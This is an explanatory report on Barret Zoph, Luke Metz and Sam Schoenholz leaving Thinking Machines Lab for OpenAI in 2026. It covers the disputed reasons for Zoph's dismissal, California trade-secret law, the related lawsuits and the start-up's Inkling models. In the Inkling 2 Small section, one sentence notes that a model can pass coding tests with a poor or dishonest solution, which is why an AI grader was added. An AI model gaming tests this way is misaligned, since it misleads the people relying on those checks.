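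This works poorly when a simulation is long because multiplying many factors together makes the answer explode or vanish, much as in a deep network. Learned optimisers have the same problem, since they too depend on thousands of steps in a row. Metz and Schoenholz published a paper about it with two colleagues in 2021, *Gradients are Not All You Need*, so they had been working together for some time before either went to OpenAI.

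### What OpenAI regained

The three researchers' careers had overlapped for a decade. Each did early work in the Google Brain Residency, which brought newcomers into research, and published a paper from it in 2016. Much of their later work dealt with getting models to train at all, whether by keeping two competing networks stable, distributing tokens among experts, or finding a starting point from which a deep network can learn. This knowledge is valuable to a company whose training runs are too expensive to repeat.

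GPT-4o was the only model in the four lists that all three worked on. OpenAI's credits for it also include the other two people reported to be leaving Thinking Machines Lab that week, Lia Guy as an architecture lead and Ian O'Connell as the runtime lead. So all five had held lead roles on the model less than two years earlier. The credits also include all six of the start-up's co-founders.

OpenAI's losses had been heaviest in post-training. Its GPT-4o credits list Zoph and Schulman as leads of the post-training organisation, and Fedus and Metz as leads of the work. Schulman, Zoph and Metz had all left by the end of 2024, and Fedus left in March 2025 to start a company. OpenAI got two of the four back when it rehired Zoph and Metz in January 2026. Zoph had built and managed a large team there, and Metz knew the software and the details of the training. Schoenholz's earlier job had probably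 been outside post-training, but his experience of optimisation is useful there too.

Their knowledge of OpenAI's own systems was less up to date because they had been away for more than a year. In that time, reinforcement learning for reasoning, the approach behind o1, had become central to the field. Zoph was credited on o1 for leadership, and Metz had a minor credit. They had, however, kept working on post-training at Thinking Machines Lab, which offered customers reinforcement learning through Tinker.

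## Was Zoph already leaving, or was he dismissed first?

All sides agree that Murati dismissed Zoph on 14 January 2026, and he has since referred to his "termination", but they dispute why she did it. People who described her reasons to reporters cited poor work and misconduct, while Zoph says the company fired him only after learning that he would be leaving. He probably told Murati two days before she dismissed him that he might leave, so his plan to leave is likely part of the explanation, but she may also have had complaints unrelated to OpenAI.

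### The allegations

Murati gave no reasons in her post on X. Accounts of them come mostly from people relaying what she told her staff, and these accounts differ. Robison's sources cited "unethical conduct", as did a person with knowledge of the situation who spoke to The Information. Another person told The Information that the reasons were "poor performance and speaking with competitors". In August, Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) quoted Murati as telling staff about "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues".

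These could all be partial accounts of one statement. The wording still matters, because poor performance is not unethical and people often talk to competitors about jobs. Someone who read only "unethical conduct" would probably have imagined something worse than a reader of The Information's other version. Even if many people confirm what Murati said at the meeting, that doesn't show it was true.

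WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* cites a source with direct knowledge who said the start-up's leaders believed Zoph had been involved in serious misconduct in 2025. According to this source, the alleged misconduct broke Murati's trust in him, and she fired him over problems that arose afterwards. The article does not specify what the misconduct was.

The allegation with the most serious legal implications is that Zoph passed confidential information to competitors. WIRED first reported it on the Wednesday evening, citing a source whose claim it could not verify. Its follow-up article said only that Thinking Machines had raised concerns internally about whether he had done so, at around the time it learned he was returning to OpenAI. But WIRED's source also said that Murati fired him before she knew where he was going. If both statements are right, the concerns arose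 around the time of the dismissal or after it, so they may not have been a reason for it. Many companies would have the same concerns if their technology chief were joining a rival. Nobody has published evidence that Zoph disclosed anything.

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account the following week, which The Independent relayed in *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*. According to the Journal's sources, Murati had learned the previous summer that Zoph was in a relationship with a colleague who did not report to him. From July, Zoph worked in a technical role with fewer responsibilities, and in the months before his dismissal Murati had concerns about his productivity. In a tense meeting two days before she fired him, Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions, and Murati responded by asking why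 he had not been doing his job.

### Zoph's reply and Simo's memo

Zoph did not respond to WIRED that week, but he told the Journal that the start-up had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

He also responded to the complaint about his work. He told the Journal that managers commonly go back to individual technical work, and that he had done so for two months and taken part in several projects. He said he had also taken time off in the winter for family reasons. If so, the change of role and the time off could explain at least some of what Murati saw as low productivity.

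Zoph's quoted denial is about what the company told him, not directly about whether the conduct took place. Nobody at Thinking Machines Lab had publicly said what the conduct was, so he had little to deny. Murati could have criticised his work on the Monday and listed reasons to her staff on the Wednesday without ever telling Zoph that she was firing him for those reasons. His statement and the reports of what she told staff would then both be accurate. The Independent also paraphrases him as saying that the company never cited performance issues to him at all. That is harder to reconcile with the Journal's account of the meeting, but it goes further than his quoted words.

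Simo's memo supports Zoph's account of the timing. Simo wrote that Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he "was considering leaving", in the wording that Kahn and Goldman reproduce from Bloomberg. Simo also addressed the reports that Murati had fired him for "unethical reasons", writing, "We do not share these concerns."

Simo did not explain what she meant by that last sentence. OpenAI might have looked into the allegations and found nothing to support them, it might have known roughly what had happened and considered it unimportant, or it might simply have trusted a former colleague.

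The memo doesn't independently confirm Zoph's story either. Simo presumably heard about the Monday conversation from Zoph, since there is no sign that she was present. She also had reason to reassure employees about a man she had just hired into a senior post. Murati had reason to favor the opposite account, because she was trying to raise money and investors would probably worry less about an executive she had removed for good reason than about one who preferred to work for a competitor.

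Accounts of what Zoph told Murati have become firmer over time. Simo wrote in her memo on the day that he was "considering" leaving. Zoph himself told the Journal that the company had learned he "would be" leaving. By August, according to Shopifreaks, his position was that he had already given notice that he was leaving for another job. The memo's wording is probably the safest, because it is the earliest and Simo would have had good reason to write that he had resigned if she thought he had.

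"Considering" also fits the Journal's report of the meeting, which by its dates took place on the same Monday. Zoph would have had little reason to ask for more power at a company he had definitely decided to leave. He may still have been willing to stay on better terms, with OpenAI as an alternative if Murati refused. This is an inference, and he has not described the conversation that way.

### What "in the works for several weeks" establishes

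Simo's remark that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks" is weak evidence against the claim that Murati fired Zoph for misconduct, though people have often cited it as a rebuttal. OpenAI could have worked on the move for weeks before Zoph accepted an offer, and without Murati knowing about the talks. Even if he had signed a contract before Christmas, she could have fired him in January for a reason unrelated to his move.

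To tell the possible explanations apart, we would need to know whether Murati would have fired Zoph that Wednesday if he had not said he might leave, and whether she would have done so without any complaints about him.

| Explanation | If he had not said he might leave | If she had had no complaints |
|---|---|---|
| She fired him for cause | She fires him anyway | He keeps his job |
| His plan to leave provoked her | He keeps his job | She fires him anyway |
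| It took both | He keeps his job | He keeps his job |

Simo's remark is about what OpenAI was doing, so it is compatible with every row. So is the claim by WIRED's source that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. She could have known since Monday that he might leave without knowing where he would go. Separating these two pieces of knowledge resolves much of the apparent conflict between the companies' accounts.

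One of the reasons attributed to Murati for dismissing Zoph is that he had been "speaking with competitors". Simo's remark that OpenAI had been arranging to hire him for weeks supports this, since he had probably been speaking with at least one. It does not show that he gave away any secrets.

Murati's reported complaints went back to the previous summer, yet she kept Zoph on for about six months and then fired him within two days of the Monday conversation. The old complaints don't explain that timing well, so something that happened on or just after that Monday probably changed her mind. It could have been the news that he might leave, the argument over his authority, or something she found out about his talks with competitors. Most plausibly, she already had doubts about him, and the prospect of his leaving, or the way he raised it, removed her remaining reason to put up with them. The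 evidence for this is moderate at best, because the account of the earlier complaints rests largely on anonymous sources.

### Which facts are firm, and which records would settle the rest

Apart from the dismissal itself, the best-established fact is that on the Monday Zoph had raised the possibility of leaving. Simo said so in writing, Zoph says Thinking Machines Lab knew, and the company has not publicly denied it. The Journal's sources separately describe a confrontation on what must have been the same day.

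The alleged misconduct in 2025, the complaints about productivity and the concern over confidential information all come from unnamed sources. A second unnamed source gave WIRED a different explanation, that the departures followed a long disagreement within the start-up over its product, technology and future. That would help explain why three people left together, which a complaint about Zoph alone does not. Both companies declined to comment to WIRED.

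The most useful document would be a record from before Monday 12 January, such as a draft termination agreement or a note of a board discussion, showing that Murati or her board had decided to dismiss Zoph before he told her he might leave. If no such record exists, that would be weak evidence against the claim that she fired him purely for cause, since people at small companies often make such decisions without writing them down.

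Zoph's termination letter would be less decisive. It would show whether the company gave him a reason, the point on which he has been most specific. But employers in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so a letter that gave none would not show that Murati had none. OpenAI's offer letter and the date he accepted it would show whether he was still only "considering" leaving when he spoke to her.

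None of these records is public. They might come out in a lawsuit, where each side can demand documents from the other, but there appears to have been none between Thinking Machines Lab and Zoph or OpenAI.

### What California law allows

California, where Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI are both based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor. In many other places, Thinking Machines Lab could have tried to use one to keep Zoph from joining a rival for some months. Under California law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, a contract is void to the extent that anyone is "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The few exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

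The section also requires courts to read this rule broadly and to strike down non-compete terms in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", so an employer can't save one by limiting it to a single rival or to three months. The rule applies even when the person restricted did not sign the contract, so it would also cover an agreement between two companies not to hire each other's researchers. According to a guide by Vaquill, which checked the wording on the legislature's website in October 2026, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation of a companion section that makes it unlawful to put such terms in employment contracts.

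OpenAI was therefore free to hire Zoph the day he lost his job, whatever the reason for his dismissal, and would have been equally free if he had resigned.

Employees have less freedom before they leave. Section 16600 does not remove the duties people owe an employer while they still work for it, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. An executive may look for another job, but could be in serious trouble for giving the new employer confidential documents while still working for the old one. Zoph was still an officer of Thinking Machines Lab throughout the weeks that Simo mentioned, so those weeks matter more legally than the 58 minutes between the two posts.

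Trade-secret law applies both before and after someone leaves. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids taking such information by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission. It doesn't cover a person's general skill and experience. Zoph may use at OpenAI what he has learned over the years about how hard a model can be trained against a reward model before it starts exploiting the reward model's mistakes. He may not take a file of settings from the start-up's latest training runs, or use those settings from memory.

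Skill is often hard to distinguish from trade secrets, particularly in post-training, where much of the value lies in knowing which of many possible methods work. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what that person knows, so Thinking Machines Lab would have needed evidence that Zoph had taken confidential information or was likely to misuse it.

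### Why a suit would have been difficult

The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence about whether the start-up's concerns were justified. Trade-secret cases are expensive, and the company suing has to identify the secrets, at least to the court and the other side's lawyers. Suing would also have drawn more attention to the departure of the start-up's former technology chief. Thinking Machines Lab still has time to sue, because federal law allows three years from when the owner discovered the theft or should have. Zoph would have less time to sue over any remarks he considers defamatory, because California generally allows only one year.

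Elon Musk's xAI had already brought a case of this kind against OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that employees who moved there had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI and had instead pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her as finding that the suit lacked any facts indicating that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal secrets, or that they had used stolen secrets once they worked there.

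The amended complaint focused on a presentation an xAI engineer gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI wanted the engineer's knowledge because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, both of which Zoph specialises in. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and would risk liability each time if this counted as encouraging theft. OpenAI said that the engineer had never worked for it and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets. He denies wrongdoing in a separate suit xAI brought against him.

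By this standard, Thinking Machines Lab could not have built a case against OpenAI on the facts that became public in January. Four people left for OpenAI in one week, half as many as in xAI's complaint. OpenAI's recruiters presumably asked them about their work, which Lin considered normal. A claim against Zoph alone would not have required proof of wrongdoing by OpenAI, but it would have required evidence that he had taken, disclosed or used a particular secret.

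### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has brought a stronger case, though it concerns hardware rather than AI models. On 10 July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Apple also accuses the two men, one of whom is OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, of breaking their employment contracts.

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a company's staff is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

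Apple's allegations about conduct are much more specific than any from Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune (2026) reports Apple's claim that OpenAI encouraged applicants who still worked at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews, and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions at its offices. If Apple can prove this, it will have the evidence of inducement that Lin found missing from xAI's case. OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". It has also argued, much as it did against xAI, that Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

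In August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case is decided. At a hearing on 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that Apple would limit the inspections to a few employees.

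Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said someone who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this and called the accusation a distraction.

Davila never had to rule on the injunction, because the two sides reached an agreement, which he approved on 16 October. OpenAI and the other defendants agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and to preserve evidence. They had 14 days to submit copies of the devices and accounts holding Apple's information for its expert to inspect. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement does not settle whether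 anyone took trade secrets, and no court had ruled on that question as of 23 October.

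## What became of the three, and of Thinking Machines Lab, after January?

California law allowed all three men to join OpenAI in January 2026 and to leave it later. Zoph left after about five months and Metz after about seven, both for larger competitors. Nobody has reported that Schoenholz left, but it is unclear where he works now.

| | Zoph | Metz | Schoenholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at OpenAI | Head of the enterprise business | Not announced | Not announced |
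| Departure | Reported on 19 June | 21 August, according to an anonymous account on X | None reported |
| Days since 14 January | 156 | 219 | Unknown |
| Next employer | Google DeepMind, announced on 26 August | Meta, reported on 24 August | Profile still listed OpenAI in June |

The day counts are approximate. They start with Simo's announcement, because the men's first working days are not public. Zoph's count ends with the news of his departure, but his last day may have been later.

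### Zoph and the enterprise business

Simo had promised to explain soon what the three would work on. Shortly after Zoph returned, OpenAI said he would lead its push to sell AI to companies and other organisations. In his case, Kahn and Goldman had been right to suspect that reporting to Simo, on the business side, was a clue to OpenAI's plans.

His exact title is uncertain. His professional profile lists him as vice-president and general manager, but Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, calls him the head of enterprise AI sales. A head of sales finds customers and signs contracts, while a general manager is usually responsible for a whole line of business, including what the product does and whether it makes money. The profile is closer to a first-hand source, though people choose how to describe themselves.

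Enterprise work is slower and more complicated than selling subscriptions to individuals. An insurer that wants its claims staff to use ChatGPT might begin with a pilot of fifty people. Before extending this to five thousand, it will want to know where OpenAI stores policyholders' medical records, what each user will cost and whom to call when the model gets a claim wrong. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* lists pricing, data security, support and contracts among the things such customers usually check. Somebody has to be able to make promises about all of these, even though, as the article points out, different parts of a large AI company may be responsible for each.

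Zoph's background would have helped with part of this. If the model keeps breaking the insurer's rules, the fix may be more post-training, which he understood as well as almost anyone. Negotiating prices and contracts was further from the work he was known for.

The job was still important. According to Field, OpenAI had promised to give up "side quests" and focus on enterprise and coding before its planned IPO.

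Field broke the news in The Verge on 19 June that Zoph was leaving OpenAI. The company confirmed it, and Zoph posted a goodbye message in its Slack, but neither gave a public reason. Field also mentioned the January reports about a relationship with a colleague, which could lead readers to connect his two departures. WinBuzzer rightly warns that those allegations don't prove why he left OpenAI.

OpenAI had not publicly named a successor by 23 June, and it is still unclear who took over the enterprise business.

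Zoph announced on 26 August that he was joining Google DeepMind to work on reinforcement learning and post-training. 凤凰网 gives his title as vice-president of research and quotes a Google spokesman, Thomas Schoenfelder, who said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his experience in both fields to the team behind Gemini, Google's main family of models. Zoph had left Google in 2022, and he returned to roughly the work he had done before he became an executive in charge of sales. This might mean that the enterprise job did not suit him, though Google would probably have offered him this kind of work whatever had happened at OpenAI.

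### Simo's leave

By then Simo, who had hired the three men, was no longer running OpenAI's products and business. She had gone on medical leave in April, and on 9 July she announced that her recovery from a worsening chronic illness would take longer than she had expected and that she would become a part-time adviser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*). OpenAI split her duties three ways. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had taken charge of product strategy when her leave began.

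In January, Simo announced that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, and Zoph to her. If Simo's leave began about three months before her later announcement, Zoph worked under her for roughly twelve weeks and stayed for another ten while she was away. By the second week of July, both Zoph and Simo had left their posts. Metz left about six weeks later.

The order of events is only weak evidence that Simo's absence led to both departures. She was still officially on temporary leave when Zoph left, neither man has publicly connected his exit with hers, and it is not known whom Metz reported to after June. Her absence could still have been a factor, since a new executive often depends on the person who hired him and a replacement may have different plans.

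### Metz and Schoenholz

Fried reported on 24 August, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Metz had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI research group. He was to start that week and report to Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had joined Meta ten months earlier.

An anonymous account on X was first to report the move, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. The account posted on Friday 21 August that Metz had left OpenAI, and on Saturday that he had joined Meta. Fried credits it with several other correct reports of researchers changing jobs, so the dates are plausible, but neither company has confirmed when he resigned.

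He moved between frontier labs twice in eight months, from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI in January and from OpenAI to Meta in August. The Next Web counts three moves, probably because he worked for three companies in that time.

Metz has not said publicly why he left either company, Meta has not said what he will work on, and OpenAI has not commented. Nobody has reported his pay. People on X guessed it was in the billions, apparently because Meta had made such offers to others.

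Some also joked that OpenAI must have a six-month vesting cliff, meaning that employees get none of their promised shares until they have stayed six months. Metz left about five weeks after that point, which would fit, but the news of Zoph's departure came 25 days before it, when a cliff would have given him a reason to stay a little longer. Nobody has published either man's terms, so the dates are very weak evidence about money.

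Even less is public about Schoenholz. His professional profile still listed OpenAI as his employer in June 2026, and no later source gives his position. He may well still be there, but he has attracted much less attention than the other two, so the lack of any report that he has left is weaker evidence than it would be for Zoph.

### Thinking Machines Lab's money and computing power

Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a funding round when the three men left, but the talks ended without a deal. The company had wanted a valuation of $50 billion or more, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026).

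Thinking Machines Lab's position soon looked better. In March, the company and Nvidia announced that they would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing systems over several years, starting in early 2027. AI companies often measure data centres by the electricity they need, and a gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Nvidia also invested a further, undisclosed amount in the start-up.

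New fundraising talks became public on 3 September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the amount at $1 billion or more, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The Information soon revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but many other outlets had already repeated the lower figure. The larger sum fits the Nvidia agreement better, since $1 billion would pay for only a small part of a gigawatt of computing.

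On these terms, the new money would bring the valuation to $45 billion to $46 billion, and investors would receive 11% to 13% of the company. In July 2025, investors received about a sixth of it for $2 billion. Murati would therefore raise about three times as much cash for a smaller share, in a year when the company lost three of its five remaining co-founders.

The investment had not closed by 6 November, when *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), on the Russian business site RB.RU, still described the company as preparing to raise $5 billion. The $40 billion, like the $50 billion before it, is therefore a price under discussion.

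There are other reasons to treat it carefully. Accel, which may lead the round, and Nvidia, which may supply about half of the money, already own shares because they invested in 2025. The Information's reporter Amir Efrati traced the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which led that earlier round. Existing shareholders benefit when a new round raises the value of their shares. Nvidia would also get some of its cash back, because the start-up will spend heavily on Nvidia's chips. An offer from an investor with neither interest would be better evidence of how investors view Thinking Machines Lab without Zoph and Metz.

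Thinking Machines Lab had no revenue when it raised its first $2 billion. By September its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was in the hundreds of millions of dollars according to The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo, and above $100 million according to TechCrunch. Both figures come from people close to the business. A $40 billion valuation would be 400 times revenue of $100 million, or 80 times revenue of $500 million. Either multiple is very high, but customers were evidently paying for Tinker after the exits.

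### The Inkling models

In January Thinking Machines Lab still had no model of its own. On 15 July it released one, Inkling, with public weights that anyone can download and adapt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the model "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommends it as a base for fine-tuning on Tinker.

In one demonstration, the company asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e", which is hard to achieve with instructions alone. Inkling planned the work, wrote training examples and a test, and ran the fine-tuning job on Tinker. The new version avoided the letter.

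Inkling is a mixture of experts, a design that Zoph and Fedus simplified in 2021. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them, about 4%, for each token. The design had become common, so its use here isn't a sign of Zoph's influence in particular. On a leaderboard where people compared web apps without knowing which model had made them, Inkling scored 1257 and the best model scored 1333. If the leaderboard uses chess's usual Elo scale, Inkling would win about 39% of comparisons with the leader.

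One would like to know whether Inkling was mostly finished before Zoph and Metz left. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the main training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, and Inkling learned from 45 trillion tokens:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

If each chip completes 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 4,000 chips would finish the run in about 32 days. The chip count and speed are assumptions, but the estimate shows that the company could have done the whole run after January. Preparing the data, testing designs and building the software take much longer, and the departing researchers may have contributed to that work.

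According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data generated by other developers' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Zoph and Metz had specialised in roughly that phase. Their absence might have made a shortcut more attractive, but the technique is widespread and would have been useful to a young company anyway.

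Later models are better evidence of what the remaining staff could do. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 30 July 2026) presents a model that performs about as well as Inkling with little more than a quarter of its parameters. On 5 November the company introduced a second generation with Inkling 2 Small. Developers could use it through Tinker immediately, and the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing.

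Reinforcement learning was central to this model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a single large training run that included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. A model can pass a coding task's automatic tests with a poor or dishonest solution, so for many tasks the company added an AI grader that also judged the model's approach.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on a general index in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), 18 more than Inkling-Small and level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. On a test of automating office work, the score rose from 5% to 46%. Some of the improvement came from letting the model work longer, as it produced about four times as much text per task. Artificial Analysis calculated that it would be the best open-weight model from outside China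 once Thinking Machines released the weights.

The best closed models were still well ahead. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test of writing fast code for graphics chips, Inkling 2 Small solved about 54 of 69 tasks on average, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63. Still, the lab made its clearest progress in a model that depended heavily on post-training, even though it had lost its two leading post-training specialists.

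### Who left and who stayed

Two of the six co-founders remain, Murati and Schulman. Tulloch had left before January, and Weng stepped down in July for health reasons, though she signed with OpenAI two days later. Schulman's staying is particularly important because he and Zoph had led post-training together at OpenAI.

Soumith Chintala has run the technical work since Zoph's dismissal. He was already on the staff, so Murati did not have to look for a new technology chief during a funding round.

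According to Стаценко's summary, a third of the team has left, some for Meta. The summary does not give a period or make clear whether the third is of the original team or of everyone who has worked there. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the company lists about 100 employees in early 2026, so the five people who left or were reported to be leaving in the week of 14 January would be about 5% of the staff. If the third is of a team of roughly that size, most of the departures happened at other times.

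Murati's position seems secure. The Next Web reports that she has voting control over the board on major decisions, so unhappy investors could not easily replace her. She kept largely out of public view until June, when she previewed what the company calls interaction models, which are meant to work with people in real time. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, calls the preview her first appearance in 18 months.

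### How much the January exits caused

Some effects are clear. Zoph's dismissal led directly to Chintala's promotion, and the departures took away two co-founders and a specialist in optimisation.

The failed funding round is the most serious loss that the January departures could plausibly have caused. The Next Web writes that they were part of the reason. That is likely, since they came while Murati was raising money and surprised the investors she was approaching. But the $50 billion valuation she sought was ambitious for a company with one new product and no model of its own. In September, when the company had a model, a large computing agreement and substantial revenue, investors were discussing $40 billion. If $50 billion was too much for the stronger company, it may have been too much in January even with Zoph and Metz on the staff.

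The later departures are harder to connect with the January exits. Weng gave health as her reason for leaving. Meta had been recruiting the company's researchers since 2025 and would probably have hired more of them anyway. The resignations that week suggest that the January exits led some colleagues to reconsider their own plans, but there is no direct evidence that they had the same effect months later.

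Thinking Machines Lab had not published a schedule for its Inkling model that would show whether it was late. The company might have released a better model, or released it sooner, if Zoph and Metz had stayed. But the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Zoph had been in a reduced technical role since July 2025, and he said he had taken time off that winter. If so, the company had already gone months without much of the work his title implied, and his departure probably hurt its reputation more than its research.

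## Why did OpenAI want them back, and what does this show about its recruiting?

OpenAI probably wanted Zoph mainly to help run its enterprise business. Before rehiring him, it had made sales to companies a priority for 2026, and it gave him that job about a week after he came back. Its reasons for wanting Metz and Schoenholz are much less clear.

Most explanations that circulated in January were about why the three men would leave Thinking Machines Lab. Better pay, shares closer to a stock-market listing, more computing power and doubts about the start-up's products could make someone accept an offer from OpenAI, but they don't explain why OpenAI made one. Only two explanations concerned OpenAI's motives. One was that it needed leaders for its enterprise business. The other, suggested by an anonymous former researcher, was that Simo wanted to disrupt a rival's fundraising.

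### The enterprise business

On 8 December 2025 Altman told editors and news executives at a lunch in New York that OpenAI would prioritize selling AI to businesses in 2026, as Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026*. This was about five weeks before the rehiring. If OpenAI's talks with the three men lasted "several weeks", as Simo said, they began at around the same time as the lunch.

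OpenAI had reason to hurry. *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI’s aggressive commercial pivot* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's share of business use of AI had nearly halved since 2023 while Anthropic was gaining quickly.

About a week after the announcement, Simo sent staff another memo, which The Information obtained and Goldman (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC*. Simo put Zoph in charge of selling AI products to businesses and introduced a "general manager" structure for ChatGPT, enterprise, advertising and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The aim was to bring research, product and engineering closer together. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, stopped leading product and engineering for enterprise customers but remained in charge of OpenAI's commercial functions.

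So Zoph was probably taking over the product and engineering work that Lightcap gave up, which fits the "general manager" on his professional profile better than "head of sales". OpenAI had also just hired Denise Dresser, previously chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, to run sales as chief revenue officer. On 8 April, Dresser (2026) wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that she had just finished her first 90 days, so she started in about the second week of January, within days of Zoph's return.

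OpenAI had a new revenue chief to negotiate contracts, but it may well have wanted a post-training researcher to decide what its business products should do. Aliisa Rosenthal, OpenAI's first head of sales, told Goldman that by the time she left, her team worked in a different building from product and engineering. Customers' complaints about how the model behaved did not easily reach the people who could retrain it, a group Zoph had managed.

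The enterprise explanation is the best supported, because it rests on a memo by the executive who hired Zoph and on a priority Altman had already stated. But OpenAI may have decided to hire Zoph first and found him a job afterwards.

### Reporting to Simo instead of Chen

Kahn and Goldman gave two possible reasons why the three would report to Simo's side of the company rather than to Chen, the head of research. The men might want to do more product work and applied research than they could at Thinking Machines Lab, or Simo might have seized a chance to disrupt a competitor.

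The second memo supports the product explanation in Zoph's case, though it is evidence only of what OpenAI wanted from him. He may have preferred a research post and taken the job on offer. Another possible explanation is that the three went into Simo's organisation simply because she had recruited them.

The reporting line is more surprising for Metz and Schoenholz. Metz knew the software that runs reinforcement learning, and Schoenholz specialised in optimisation. Neither skill has much to do with selling software to companies. They might have worked on adapting OpenAI's models for large customers, which would have resembled their work on Tinker. Or they might have done much the same research under Zoph, who trusted them, as they would have done under Chen. OpenAI never announced their jobs, and a person's manager is often a poor guide to what that person works on.

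### The suggestion that Simo wanted to hurt a rival

The claim about Murati's fundraising comes from one anonymous former OpenAI researcher who was in contact with employees at Thinking Machines Lab. The researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo saw an opportunity to hobble the start-up by hiring prominent staff while Murati was raising money. The researcher could probably learn from those employees how the hiring affected the company, but was less likely to know Simo's reasons for it.

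The later collapse of the $50 billion talks doesn't show why OpenAI hired the three men, because hiring them purely for their ability would have done the same damage.

Zoph's job is better evidence, and it counts against the suggestion. An executive who only wanted to weaken a competitor could have given him a vague advisory role, but Simo gave him one of OpenAI's most important businesses. The timing of the announcement is weak evidence too. Simo published her post 58 minutes after Murati's, which looked aggressive, but Murati had chosen the day by dismissing Zoph, and OpenAI had little reason to wait after that.

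Gizmodo called the hiring "personal" for a different reason. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Murati supplied Slack screenshots that helped make the case against Altman before the board fired him in 2023. Altman may well have resented this. But Simo joined OpenAI's staff only in 2025, and nobody has reported that Altman told her to target Murati's company. Simo may have welcomed the trouble for Thinking Machines Lab, but there is little sign that it was a goal of the hiring.

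### Pay, and shares that people can sell

The same former researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that people "are being offered insane packages to return to OpenAI". This claim is more credible than the one about Simo's motives, because employees who receive large offers tend to tell their friends. It is still second-hand, and it may refer to Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz or only to the colleagues who were thinking of following them. Nobody has reported what OpenAI paid any of the three.

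OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. With about 4,000 employees, that comes to $6 billion, the total Nusca (2025) gave in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Fore also puts the awards at 46.2% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $13 billion.

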